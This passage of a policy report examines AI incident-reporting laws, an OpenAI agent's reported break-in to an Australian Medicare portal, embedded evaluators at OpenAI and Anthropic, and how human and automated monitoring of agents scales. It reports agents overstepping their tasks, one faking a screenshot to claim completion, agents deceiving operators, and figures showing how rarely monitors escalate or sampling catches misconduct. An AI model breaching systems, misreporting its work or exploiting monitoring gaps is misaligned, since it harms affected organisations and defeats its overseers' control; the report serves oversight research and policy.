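| California SB 53 | A "critical safety incident": death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; or certain deception of the developer by a model | The state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York RAISE Act | The same definition | State authorities | 72 hours |
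| EU AI Act, Article 73 (high-risk systems) | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of fundamental-rights obligations; serious harm to property or the environment | National authorities | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 days for a death, 15 days otherwise |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 (general-purpose models with systemic risk) | The same EU definition | The EU's AI Office | No fixed number of days, but without undue delay |

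Model weights are a trained model's parameters, and anyone who steals them can run the model. California's deception trigger applies when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. It does not apply to deception in a test designed to bring it out.

All these deadlines run from when the company learns of an incident, so a company with poor monitoring has a later deadline. "Discovery" is also open to argument, since it could mean when an alert appears, when an engineer understands it or when the company's lawyers agree that the incident meets the definition. A short deadline therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor and a rule that the deadline runs from when staff have reasonable grounds to suspect an incident.

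The triggers are probably a greater weakness than the deadlines. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found that the EU and California rules mostly require harm to have happened already. The only clear exception is the deception trigger in SB 53. But a developer often learns of a dangerous event without learning whether it caused harm, for example when its model helps somebody design a weapon or when someone steals the weights. International health rules deal with a similar problem by requiring governments to report a single case of smallpox, whether or not it has spread. Gomez and colleagues would similarly require developers to report a model's help with weapons of mass destruction, theft of weights and loss of control without waiting for evidence of harm.

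Reports also have to reach people who can use them. Those under Article 73 and Article 55 go to different parts of the EU's system, and *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) finds no mandate to combine or publish them. A national regulator might not connect an accident in a hospital with a fault that the AI Office already knows about. At a US Senate hearing in September, Chris Painter, the president of METR, urged the government and companies to tell the public more about unwanted behaviour by agents (Krishnan, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, 2026). Publication would help other developers learn from a failure, though a company may reasonably want to delay publishing the technical details until the victim has fixed the vulnerability.

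### Near misses and small incidents

SB 53 and the EU rules contain no general duty to report near misses and no way to add up related incidents that are each too small to report. Schwab and colleagues found the same gaps in the twenty jurisdictions they studied, none of which had a frontier developer of its own.

Gomez and colleagues tested what difference this makes by writing an eight-part procedure for deciding when an incident needs an international response and applying it to ten documented incidents. Unlike the existing laws, the procedure groups incidents that share a root cause and has a separate step for near misses. Under the procedure, five incidents needed an international response, two needed an alert and three needed no action.

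One of the five cases involved sexual deepfakes made with Grok, xAI's chatbot, which produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour at its peak. A single image might rate two or three on a five-point severity scale, but the researchers rated millions of them together at four or five. In their near-miss step, they identified an exposed database on a platform for AI agents. The exposure had done little harm but could have done a great deal.

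The exercise shows that these blind spots exist, but ten chosen cases cannot show how common they are. The researchers had also designed the procedure they were testing, and parts of it worked badly. Distress and loss of dignity did not fit the measured categories of their scale, so the deepfakes did not reach level four in any single category.

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act already makes financial firms count computer failures together if they have the same root cause. Under a similar rule for AI, a thousand thefts of $2 million through the same flaw would count as one loss of $2 billion, which would exceed California's threshold for catastrophic harm. Somebody would have to decide what counts as the same flaw and over what period to add up the losses. Sidhu and colleagues list how to count repeated failures as an unsolved problem.

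Some harms have no clear beginning or end. Gomez and colleagues cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. The estimate does not establish that ChatGPT caused any of these risk factors, and weekly reports that the number is still large would be useless. Gomez and colleagues suggest following the example of banks, which monitor fraud losses continuously and issue an alert when the losses exceed a set limit.

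Near misses can be numerous. The UK AI Security Institute recorded nineteen unsanctioned actions by agents against real systems or people in just ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A regulator that required a report on each one within 72 hours would soon have more reports than it could read. Regular summaries would be better for most near misses, with immediate reports for those that reveal a flaw in other companies' systems. Companies will also withhold reports if each one may become evidence against them. Aviation authorities investigate near misses without assigning blame for this reason, though a similar rule for AI would have to allow punishment for recklessness.

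### The Medicare breach

An incident in Australia shows how much a deadline can achieve. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, running inside the company without the usual safeguards of a public model, was researching medical spending. It failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, and retrieved public and non-public data. The government dates the access to 18 June. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, puts it between 4 and 5 am on 19 June, Australian time.

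OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after reviewing what the company described as billions of evaluation and training runs. The company emailed the Australian government on 10 September, 84 days after 18 June. It said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained publicly about the delay and said investigators would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the intrusion. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised and conceded that it should have handled its response better.

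If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August, deadlines that ran from discovery would have had the following effect.

| Deadline | Last day for notice | Days after access | Days earlier than the actual notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 hours | 15 August | 58 | 26 |
| 15 days | 27 August | 70 | 14 |
| None (what happened) | 10 September | 84 | 0 |

Saving 26 days would have been worthwhile, because the portal's weakness remained open to anyone else who found it. But 55 of the 84 days passed before 12 August, and shortening that period would have required better monitoring rather than a reporting deadline. The documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the breach by that date. Its staff may have discovered it earlier, in which case a deadline would have saved more time.

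These figures assume that the breach was reportable. On the published facts, it would not have been reportable under California's SB 53, because nobody was killed or injured, the harm was far from catastrophic and there is no sign that the agent deceived OpenAI. Even if it had been, the report would have gone to an office in California. The EU's definition would probably not have covered the breach either. A broader trigger, such as any unauthorised access by an agent to someone else's computer, would have made far more difference here than a shorter deadline.

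OpenAI also sent the notice to the wrong place, an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for public tip-offs about security flaws. Staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The Prime Minister's office and the national cyber security coordinator learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email. A single official address with somebody on duty would have removed much of this delay at little cost.

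Australia plans to make incident reporting compulsory. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that the company would support this, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026). On 10 November the government announced a regulator with power to penalise frontier companies that fail to report incidents "rapidly", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*.

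The government has not yet published a bill or defined "rapidly". It has accepted a review's recommendations to consider time limits for reporting misaligned behaviour and cyber incidents involving agents, and to explore protections for those who report near misses. Companies will want to know how officials may use the information in a report before they volunteer any, but the announcement does not address limits on that use, as the law firm Piper Alderman points out in *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026).

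### Employees as a second route

Official reports come from the company, which may decide that an incident does not meet the definition of a reportable incident, or may keep quiet about it. Employees can supply the same information without the company's agreement if the law protects them from dismissal and other retaliation.

SB 53 protects employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents when they report concerns to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. They need reasonable cause to believe that the developer has broken the law, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass the reports to their officers and directors.

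That last duty addresses the failure to pass on warnings before the Hugging Face attack. An anonymous channel would have given a worried member of the OpenAI team that saw the early signs another way to reach the company's leaders. But the statute guarantees only quarterly briefings for directors, which would have been too slow to stop the attack.

California's whistleblower protection is narrow. An engineer who builds test environments, or a contractor who reads transcripts, may not count as responsible for safety risks. An employee who thinks a breach like the one at Medicare is being kept from its victim would also struggle to show a catastrophic risk, and would have to rely on more general employment law. EU protection is broader. The AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower directive to breaches of the Act, and the directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees.

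Whistleblowers can report only what somebody inside the company has noticed. Nothing in the tabled documents suggests that anyone at OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach in June or July, so probably nobody could have reported it then. But between 12 August and 10 September, members of the security team knew about the breach and the Australian government did not, so a protected employee could have told the government before the company did.

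## Independent audits and evaluators inside companies

Registers and incident reports depend on what a developer discloses, so someone else has to check whether the disclosures are accurate and complete. In an independent audit, a body that the developer does not control examines the developer's claims and controls. In 2026, Illinois, the White House and several AI companies all committed to audits of some kind, but the terms vary widely. Some evaluators now work inside a laboratory and have months to investigate, while other commitments let the company choose both the auditor and the scope of the audit.

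### The parts of an audit

An auditor tests a claim against a standard. The value of the result depends on what evidence the auditor can reach, how competent the auditor is, who chose and paid them, who reads the findings, and what happens if the findings are bad. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of one such examination in unusual detail. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed to spend six weeks at OpenAI from early December 2026.

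| Part of the audit | Transluce's terms at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Claim | OpenAI's own tests catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking (gaming the score instead of doing the task) |
| Standard | No agreed pass mark; Transluce will describe its working conditions according to a published standard called AEF-1 |
| Access | A handful of models, including at least one that only OpenAI's staff use, with their full written reasoning; selected tests; many transcripts; OpenAI decides on any further requests |
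| Qualifications | OpenAI approves each team member and can screen for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest |
| Choice and payment | OpenAI chose Transluce, which takes no fee; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| Readers | A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board receives the full findings; the public receives a version from which OpenAI can ask to remove non-public information |
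| Consequences | Transluce can take disputes to executives and the board committee, but the published terms contain no duty to act on its findings |

The claim being audited limits what the rest of the audit can show. A company can obtain a favourable report on a narrow claim, and *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026) warns that customers may mistake it for an endorsement of the whole system. Avani Desai runs Schellman, a firm that sells AI assurance, so she has a commercial interest in more demanding audits. But OpenAI also thinks that a useful report should specify which claim the test set-up was meant to examine, because the software around a model affects how the model uses tools and recovers from mistakes.

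Restrictions on who can read an auditor's findings can matter as much as restrictions on the auditor's access. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about internal-only models. The model behind most of the Hugging Face attack was internal-only, so if Transluce found similar behaviour in its successor, the board committee would learn of it but the public would not.

### Documents, models and incidents

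Auditors can review a company's documents, test its models or investigate something that has gone wrong. A document review is the cheapest of the three and checks whether the company's evidence supports its conclusions. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, for example, covers part of the risk report that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued in February 2026. METR used a version that included five passages Anthropic had withheld from the public, along with a draft of an internal review and the company's answers to more than two dozen questions. A reviewer with this material can catch a bad inference but is unlikely to discover an incident that the company never noticed.

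When outsiders test a model, they produce evidence that does not depend on the company's account of it. Until recently, they mostly tested the finished version shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Dangerous behaviour may appear while staff use a model internally, and a model may recognise that it is being tested. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model. As an evaluator, Apollo benefits from wider access, but the July attack supports its argument because the main model involved was never going to have a pre-release test.

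Investigators start with a known event and work backwards. METR's proposed method includes reading transcripts, interviewing employees and studying the training conditions that may have encouraged the behaviour, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This can explain one failure in depth, but only after it has happened, and it covers little else.

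A company that has commissioned only a document review can truthfully say that outsiders have audited it, so anyone relying on that claim should ask what kind of audit it was.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, named after the term that Trump prefers to "artificial intelligence". Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out the four layers of control that it asks of companies training and deploying frontier models:

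1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and should ensure that models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it identifies.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
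4. An independent committee of the board of directors oversees the people running the controls and both sets of auditors, receives their reports and ensures that the company fixes the problems.

Only the third layer involves an outsider, who reports to the company's own board. None of the four layers includes reporting the findings to a regulator or the public. A conscientious board could still make good use of the findings.

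The Accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and told reporters that AI firms should police themselves. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) notes that the signatories agreed only that turning the measures into law may make sense "over time". The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which the law firm thinks may raise antitrust concerns. Plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development.

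The first deadlines came two months later, when members of the administration's AI task force met the companies on 3 December. The news service CNA reported the resulting milestones.

| Deadline | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for introducing controls that monitor alignment in critical areas and keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
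| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for internal controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance with the Accord |

Under this timetable, each company hires its auditor a month before the minimum standards are due. The auditor could use that month to help write the standards, but Desai warns that a firm that helped design controls may not judge them objectively. The announced milestones also include no date for completing an audit, so a company could meet all of them by February without an outsider having examined any of its models.

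### Audit duties in Illinois and California

Illinois's SB 315 requires audits from January 2028. Crowell & Moring single out this requirement among the recent state laws, which otherwise focus on published safety plans and incident reports. The proposed federal FRONTIER Act would also include independent evaluation. The main advantage of a statute over the Accord is that a company cannot abandon the audit when the results become inconvenient.

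The legal duty does not settle what the auditor should look for. Large developers in Illinois, as in California and New York, write their own safety frameworks. An auditor who compares a company's conduct with its framework can show that the company broke its promises, but not that the promises were too weak. This could reward vagueness, because a developer that promises to "monitor agents appropriately" will pass more easily than one that promises to review every severe alert within 30 minutes.

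California has concentrated on the auditors. According to Crowell & Moring, laws signed in October 2026 create a process for validating AI auditors. The state's two main measures are AB 1405 and SB 813. In its 2025 form, AB 1405 required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and gave the public a way to report their misconduct. SB 813 began that year as a plan to have the attorney general approve private bodies that could certify AI models, and to give developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits.

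A register of auditors makes it easier to identify and exclude bad ones, but it does not require anyone to commission an audit. The Illinois duty creates demand for audits but does not by itself ensure a supply of competent firms, so the two approaches would work better together. The original SB 813 had a further problem, because a developer that is protected in court by a certificate has a strong reason to look for a lenient certifier, and certifiers that want its business have a reason to be lenient.

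### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

An embedded evaluator is an outsider who works inside a developer with continuing access to its models and records. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to bringing in embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then promised that evaluators at his company would have "employee-like access".

The two companies found it harder to agree on what the evaluators could publish. Amodei had said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication, according to two people quoted anonymously in The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that trade secrets would leak, or that evaluators would take them to rivals. They discussed having employees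 watch the evaluators and stopping evaluators from working at two laboratories at once. Anthropic replied that this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions. OpenAI said it wanted to remove confidential information but did not seek approval over the full text of reports.

By 15 October Anthropic had given six METR employees company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, roughly what its own risk assessment teams have. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted content.

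These terms do not apply to all of Anthropic's evaluators. The company is developing three tiers of access:

- In the first tier, evaluators conduct narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is in this tier and is reviewing the chemical and biological weapons chapter of Anthropic's August risk report.
- In the second tier, evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can challenge publicly.
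- In the third tier, which METR occupies, evaluators have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second.

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced on 16 November that it had signed its own agreements with four organisations, each with a separate task. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) and ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describe the tasks.

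| Organisation | Task at OpenAI | Notable terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, including failures that existing monitors missed | METR sets its own priorities within that run; a second assessment, of OpenAI's monitors, has preliminary agreement |
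| Transluce | Assess OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Analyse the internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

Apollo's assignment is a good example of breaking a broad worry into claims that evidence could disprove. Its team will ask whether training rewarded subversion (attempts by a model to undermine the controls on it or its successors), whether demanding tests can provoke it, whether it has happened during internal use and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. These claims support one another. A clean record of internal use, for example, would be much weaker evidence if nobody could detect the reasoning.

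### Whether the companies kept the promise

Anthropic has largely kept its promise in METR's case. OpenAI so far has not, although it has gone beyond the usual pre-release tests. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's, and it hopes for a broader assessment in early 2027. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) similarly describes access with a defined scope.

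One important restriction limits assessors' conversations with staff. According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), if an employee who is not on an approved list contacts the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive discussion. Mowshowitz quotes Apollo as saying it can publish information from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can still disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something.

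Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told the broadcaster that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. An evaluator who sees selected records and speaks to approved staff could easily miss a lost warning like the one before the Hugging Face attack.

OpenAI answers that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators before the company fired him, thinks it is quietly abandoning Altman's promise. Transluce's own description of its access supports him on the central fact, though as a dismissed employee he may have a grievance. Mowshowitz gives OpenAI credit for voluntarily inviting credible evaluators.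 He thinks the programme plausibly satisfies the Accord, which asks for much less than Altman promised.

Even full access does not guarantee that evaluators will find a problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says that six people cannot audit a frontier laboratory. He points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. Suzu Labs stands to gain from demand for larger audits.

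A simple calculation supports him. Suppose that one transcript in 10,000 contains serious misbehaviour, and that evaluators read 1,300 transcripts at random, about as many as the Hugging Face investigators read. Their chance of finding at least one bad transcript is

1 − 0.9999^1300 ≈ 0.12

or about 12 percent. For a 95 percent chance they would have to read about 30,000. Evaluators can do better by searching where trouble is likely, and they can use AI models to read for them, but then they depend on the judgement of those models. METR's freedom to direct its own searches in OpenAI's training run is therefore valuable, because a fixed list of transcripts would take away its best way of using limited time.

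### How dependence affects evaluators

An evaluator can be under pressure even when nobody asks for a change to the report. METR and Redwood Research stood by their findings on the Hugging Face attack and praised the access that OpenAI eventually provided. But according to The Indian Express, they also acknowledged that the risk of deterring other developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced their judgement calls in drafting and editing. Their field depends on these invitations, and a harsh report might lead to fewer of them.

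Money can create a similar dependence. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) accepts that evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Another of Anthropic's evaluators is Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay Faculty directly for its work, and Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic and Accenture already run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Accenture is large enough to argue that it does not depend on Anthropic, but it would fail a stricter test in an open letter from evaluators, which is that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratory they assess.

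Marc Warner, Faculty's chief executive, told Reuters that evaluators are useful only if people can trust their reports. He has a commercial interest in being believed, and his assurance cannot replace evidence about how auditors behave when the companies they audit pay them.

### The Gujarat trial

The best evidence comes from pollution control in the Indian state of Gujarat. Many factories there had to commission a yearly environmental audit, and each chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

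The trial covered 473 factories over two years. The researchers assigned 233 of them at random to the new arrangement and left the rest under the old one. For factories in the new arrangement:

- The researchers allocated an auditor to each factory at random, so the factory had no choice.
- Auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, so a displeased factory could not withhold their pay.
- Technical staff repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, an exercise known as a back-check.
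- In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old arrangement, auditors' readings clustered just below the legal limits. Auditors reported that 7 percent of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (fine dust and soot), but independent measurements found that 59 percent did. Under the new arrangement, auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a reading complied with the limit. Auditors who worked under both arrangements at the same time reported more honestly under the new one, which suggests that the old system's problem was its incentives rather than a shortage of competent auditors.

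The factories also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in readings, and the worst polluters cut theirs the most. Honest reports probably had this effect because the regulator could impose heavy penalties, including closure, on factories that far exceeded the limits.

The trial is a limited guide to AI for two reasons. Factories in the new arrangement received the reforms as a package, so the results cannot show how much random assignment, central payment or back-checks would each achieve alone. And anyone with the right instrument can remeasure soot and compare it with a legal limit, while two competent evaluators might disagree about whether a transcript shows deception. If anything, this ambiguity makes the conflict of interest more worrying in AI, because an auditor who wants to please a client has more room for interpretation.

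### Which of the Gujarat reforms AI audits use

None of the AI arrangements uses random assignment. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, OpenAI approves Transluce's individual staff, and the signatories of the Accord hire their own auditors. Random assignment would be difficult while so few organisations have the necessary skills, but a regulator could keep a short list of qualified teams and draw from it at random. Developers could still object to a team with a real conflict of interest.

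Central payment is also missing, though some evaluators have a partial substitute in their own funding. Transluce takes no fee from OpenAI, and METR reports that it raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. A non-profit with its own money does not need a developer's approval to pay its staff, but it still needs that approval to get access. A fund financed by a levy on all frontier developers would come closer to the Gujarat model, especially if whoever ran the fund could also require developers to give the evaluators access.

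The published terms also do not provide for anyone to recheck the evaluators' work. Transluce will check OpenAI's own tests, which is useful, but nobody will repeat a sample of Transluce's analysis. A second team could grade a random tenth of the transcripts without seeing the first team's conclusions and publish how often the two disagreed. Companies would probably resist this because it means showing confidential records to more outsiders. They could reduce the risk by having the second team work on the same premises and computers as the first.

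The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that, with only about five frontier laboratories to cover, government assessors could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Officials would not depend on the companies for repeat business, but they would need expertise that governments have struggled to recruit and the power to act on what they found.

### The lack of an agreed standard

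Whoever conducts these audits has no standard for deception or loss of control comparable to the rules an accountant uses to check a company's books. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association for technology companies, argues in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) that lawmakers first need to define what an audit would measure and against what standard. The association's members would have to pay for compulsory audits, but Desai, whose firm would profit from them, has a similar complaint. The Accord does not define who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could meet the same commitment with audits of very different quality.

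The usual reply is that standards develop through practice. OpenAI says it will share what it learns from its first assessments to help establish best practices, and the signatories of the Accord plan to develop standards together. Some existing methods can also be adapted. Desai describes a joint product from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and AIUC, which runs a certification scheme for AI agents. It combines an established examination of a company's controls with technical tests of its agents, repeated every quarter. Schruers suggests building on the work of bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

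This reply is persuasive about measurement. Nobody could have written a sensible test for unauthorised teamwork among a thousand agents before evaluators had seen it happen, and a premature standard might lead companies to train their models to pass it. The reply is much less persuasive about independence, where other industries have decades of experience. Even without knowing how to measure deception, lawmakers could stop auditors from examining controls those auditors helped design. Doug Fiefia, a Utah state representative who spoke on the same panel as Schruers, said legislators there are already considering how to deal with companies that select and pay their own auditors.

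Evaluators have also proposed their own conditions. The open letter, signed by more than 200 researchers, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, calls for independent control of findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff and timely publication, and to disclose any redactions or limits on access. If the companies alone decide which practices become standard, they may well leave out the conditions they find most inconvenient.

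Regulators could begin by requiring every audit report to state the claim tested, who chose and paid the auditor, what access the auditor requested, what the company refused, and how redactions affected the conclusions. Transluce has already promised to publish most of this about its work at OpenAI, so the requirement would be practical even before anyone agrees on how safe a model has to be.

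## What human supervisors can and cannot review

Between audits, somebody has to supervise the agents. A person can approve each action before the agent takes it, review a sample of actions, or step in when an alarm goes off. Laws and company policies often call for "human oversight" without specifying which of these they mean. One company can now run tens of thousands of agents at once, and it could not hire enough people to approve everything they do.

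### Approval, sampling and alarms

Suppose an agent pays a company's suppliers. Under prior approval, a clerk must review and approve each payment before the agent can send it. The clerk can stop a bad payment before the money leaves, but the agent cannot work faster than the clerk.

If the clerk reviews a sample instead, the agent pays everyone straight away and the clerk later checks, say, every hundredth payment. This gives a good estimate of how often the agent makes mistakes, but the money has usually gone by the time the clerk finds one. With an alarm, software checks every payment and holds unusual ones, such as a payment to a new account, until the clerk has reviewed them. The clerk can then focus on the payments most likely to be wrong, but won't see a bad payment that looks normal.

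As people get used to an agent, they seem to move from approving its actions to intervening when it is already working. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice (update from Anthropic)* found that experienced users of Anthropic's programming agent let it act without approval more often, but also interrupted it more. In the longest sessions, the time the agent worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in three months. Relying on intervention may be sensible for a programmer who knows the code and is watching one agent, but it is much harder for somebody who supervises hundreds of agents working on other people's tasks.

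A company can also combine the three. In *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans*, Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, propose that the law require human review at clear thresholds, with a higher standard for decisions about jobs, housing, health care and other essentials. For example, the clerk might review only payments above $10,000. But they point out that each step in a chain can look minor while the whole chain does serious harm. If an agent made twenty payments of $9,000, the clerk would never see them. As with incident reports, thresholds need to count related actions together.

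### Information, authority and time

Artzt and deVadoss argue that supervision is meaningful only if the supervisor actually has the information, authority and time to stop or correct an action before it does harm.

To review an agent's work, a supervisor must be able to see what the agent did as well as what it reported. Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* describes an agent that made a fake screenshot of a web app and presented it as evidence that it had finished its task. The incident is one of 44 that METR documented in which agents went beyond their tasks, deceived their operators, or both. A supervisor who relied on the screenshot would have approved the work without real evidence that it was finished.

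Groups of agents make human review harder, because one agent may treat another's mistake as fact and act on it before anyone has looked at the whole chain. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs a small research non-profit, expects the problem to grow. He says in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (2026) that if companies automate AI research, people will depend on AI-generated explanations to understand what is happening.

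Before the Hugging Face attack, nobody with the power to switch off OpenAI's agents did so, whether one accepts OpenAI's account or Senator Josh Hawley's. Hawley alleges that the company learned of the agents' "rogue behavior" and let them carry on for weeks, according to Common Dreams' *Hawley Probe Into AI Breakout Called an Important Step*. OpenAI says the early warning did not reach the leaders responsible for the tests.

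How soon a supervisor must review an action depends on whether it can be undone. A company can correct a bad draft or restore a deleted file from a backup, so a review the next morning may be enough, but that would be too late for stolen data, which the company cannot recall. An agent should therefore need a person's approval before it does anything irreversible, even if it can do everything else without asking. A supervisor who lacks the information, authority or time to intervene cannot act as a check on the agent, but may still be blamed for what it does.

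### How many people full review would take

Anthropic has published figures that show the scale of the problem. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Assume that each agent takes 100 actions an hour and that a person needs 30 seconds to review an action. Each hour of the agents' work then requires

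30,000 × 100 × 30 seconds = 90 million seconds = 25,000 hours

of review, so 25,000 people would have to be reviewing at any moment. If they worked 40 hours a week, the company would need about 105,000 of them to cover nights and weekends.

The assumed rate of 100 actions an hour may be too high. Anthropic says its monitors analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions in August. If those decisions all came from the same 30,000 agents, each agent made about 45 an hour, and the number of reviewers needed at any moment falls to about 11,000. But 30 seconds is far too short to review a long piece of code, and The Decoder reports that human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Full review is impractical under any reasonable assumptions.

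Sampling is much cheaper, but it easily misses rare events. If a company reviews a random 1 percent of actions and ten actions are harmful, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − 0.99^10 ≈ 0.10

or about 10 percent. For a 95 percent chance, it would have to review about 26 percent. The table keeps the assumptions of 100 actions an hour and 30 seconds per review.

| Share of actions reviewed | Reviewers needed at any moment | Chance of catching at least one of 10 harmful actions | Chance of catching at least one of 100 |
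|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 250 | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 1,250 | 40% | 99% |
| 26% | 6,500 | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 100% | 25,000 | 100% | 100% |

These figures also depend on reviewers recognising every harmful action they see. If they recognised only half, the 10 percent in the first row would fall to about 5 percent.

Sampling is better at catching behaviour that recurs. The timeline of the Hugging Face attack covers about 17,600 actions, so a random 1 percent sample of the agents' actions would have included around 176 of them. A reviewer would very probably have noticed the attack, though perhaps not before the agents gained access. Companies can also sample more heavily where harm is more likely, for example when an agent contacts an outside server.

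### Who runs the monitor and who sees its alarms

Chris Painter, METR's president, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September that agents often do too much, too quickly, for humans to supervise in detail. Krishnan reports that companies instead rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Little of this activity reaches a person, according to Anthropic figures cited by Mint.

| Stage | Volume | Who or what reviews it |
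|---|---|---|
| Decisions checked before the agent acts, usually within seconds | More than 1 billion in August | Automated monitor |
| Decisions blocked | About 1 in 47,000, or roughly 21,000 in August | Automated monitor |
| Transcripts flagged afterwards | About 100,000 a week | Further automated review |
| Cases escalated | About 50 a week | People |

People therefore see about one flagged transcript in 2,000. At an assumed ten minutes each, one person could review the 50 cases in about a day, while reviewing all 100,000 flagged transcripts would take more than 400 full-time staff. That would be expensive, but would cost far less than approving every action. So the company largely chooses how many cases reach a human, and whoever sets the threshold for escalation has considerable power.

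Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026) lists the three measures by which Anthropic judges its monitoring: coverage (how much activity the monitors check), latency (how long they take) and escalation rate (how often they escalate cases). The first two are fairly easy to interpret, but a low escalation rate could mean either that the agents behave well or that the monitors miss a lot. Outsiders cannot tell which without knowing how often the monitors catch misconduct planted as a test.

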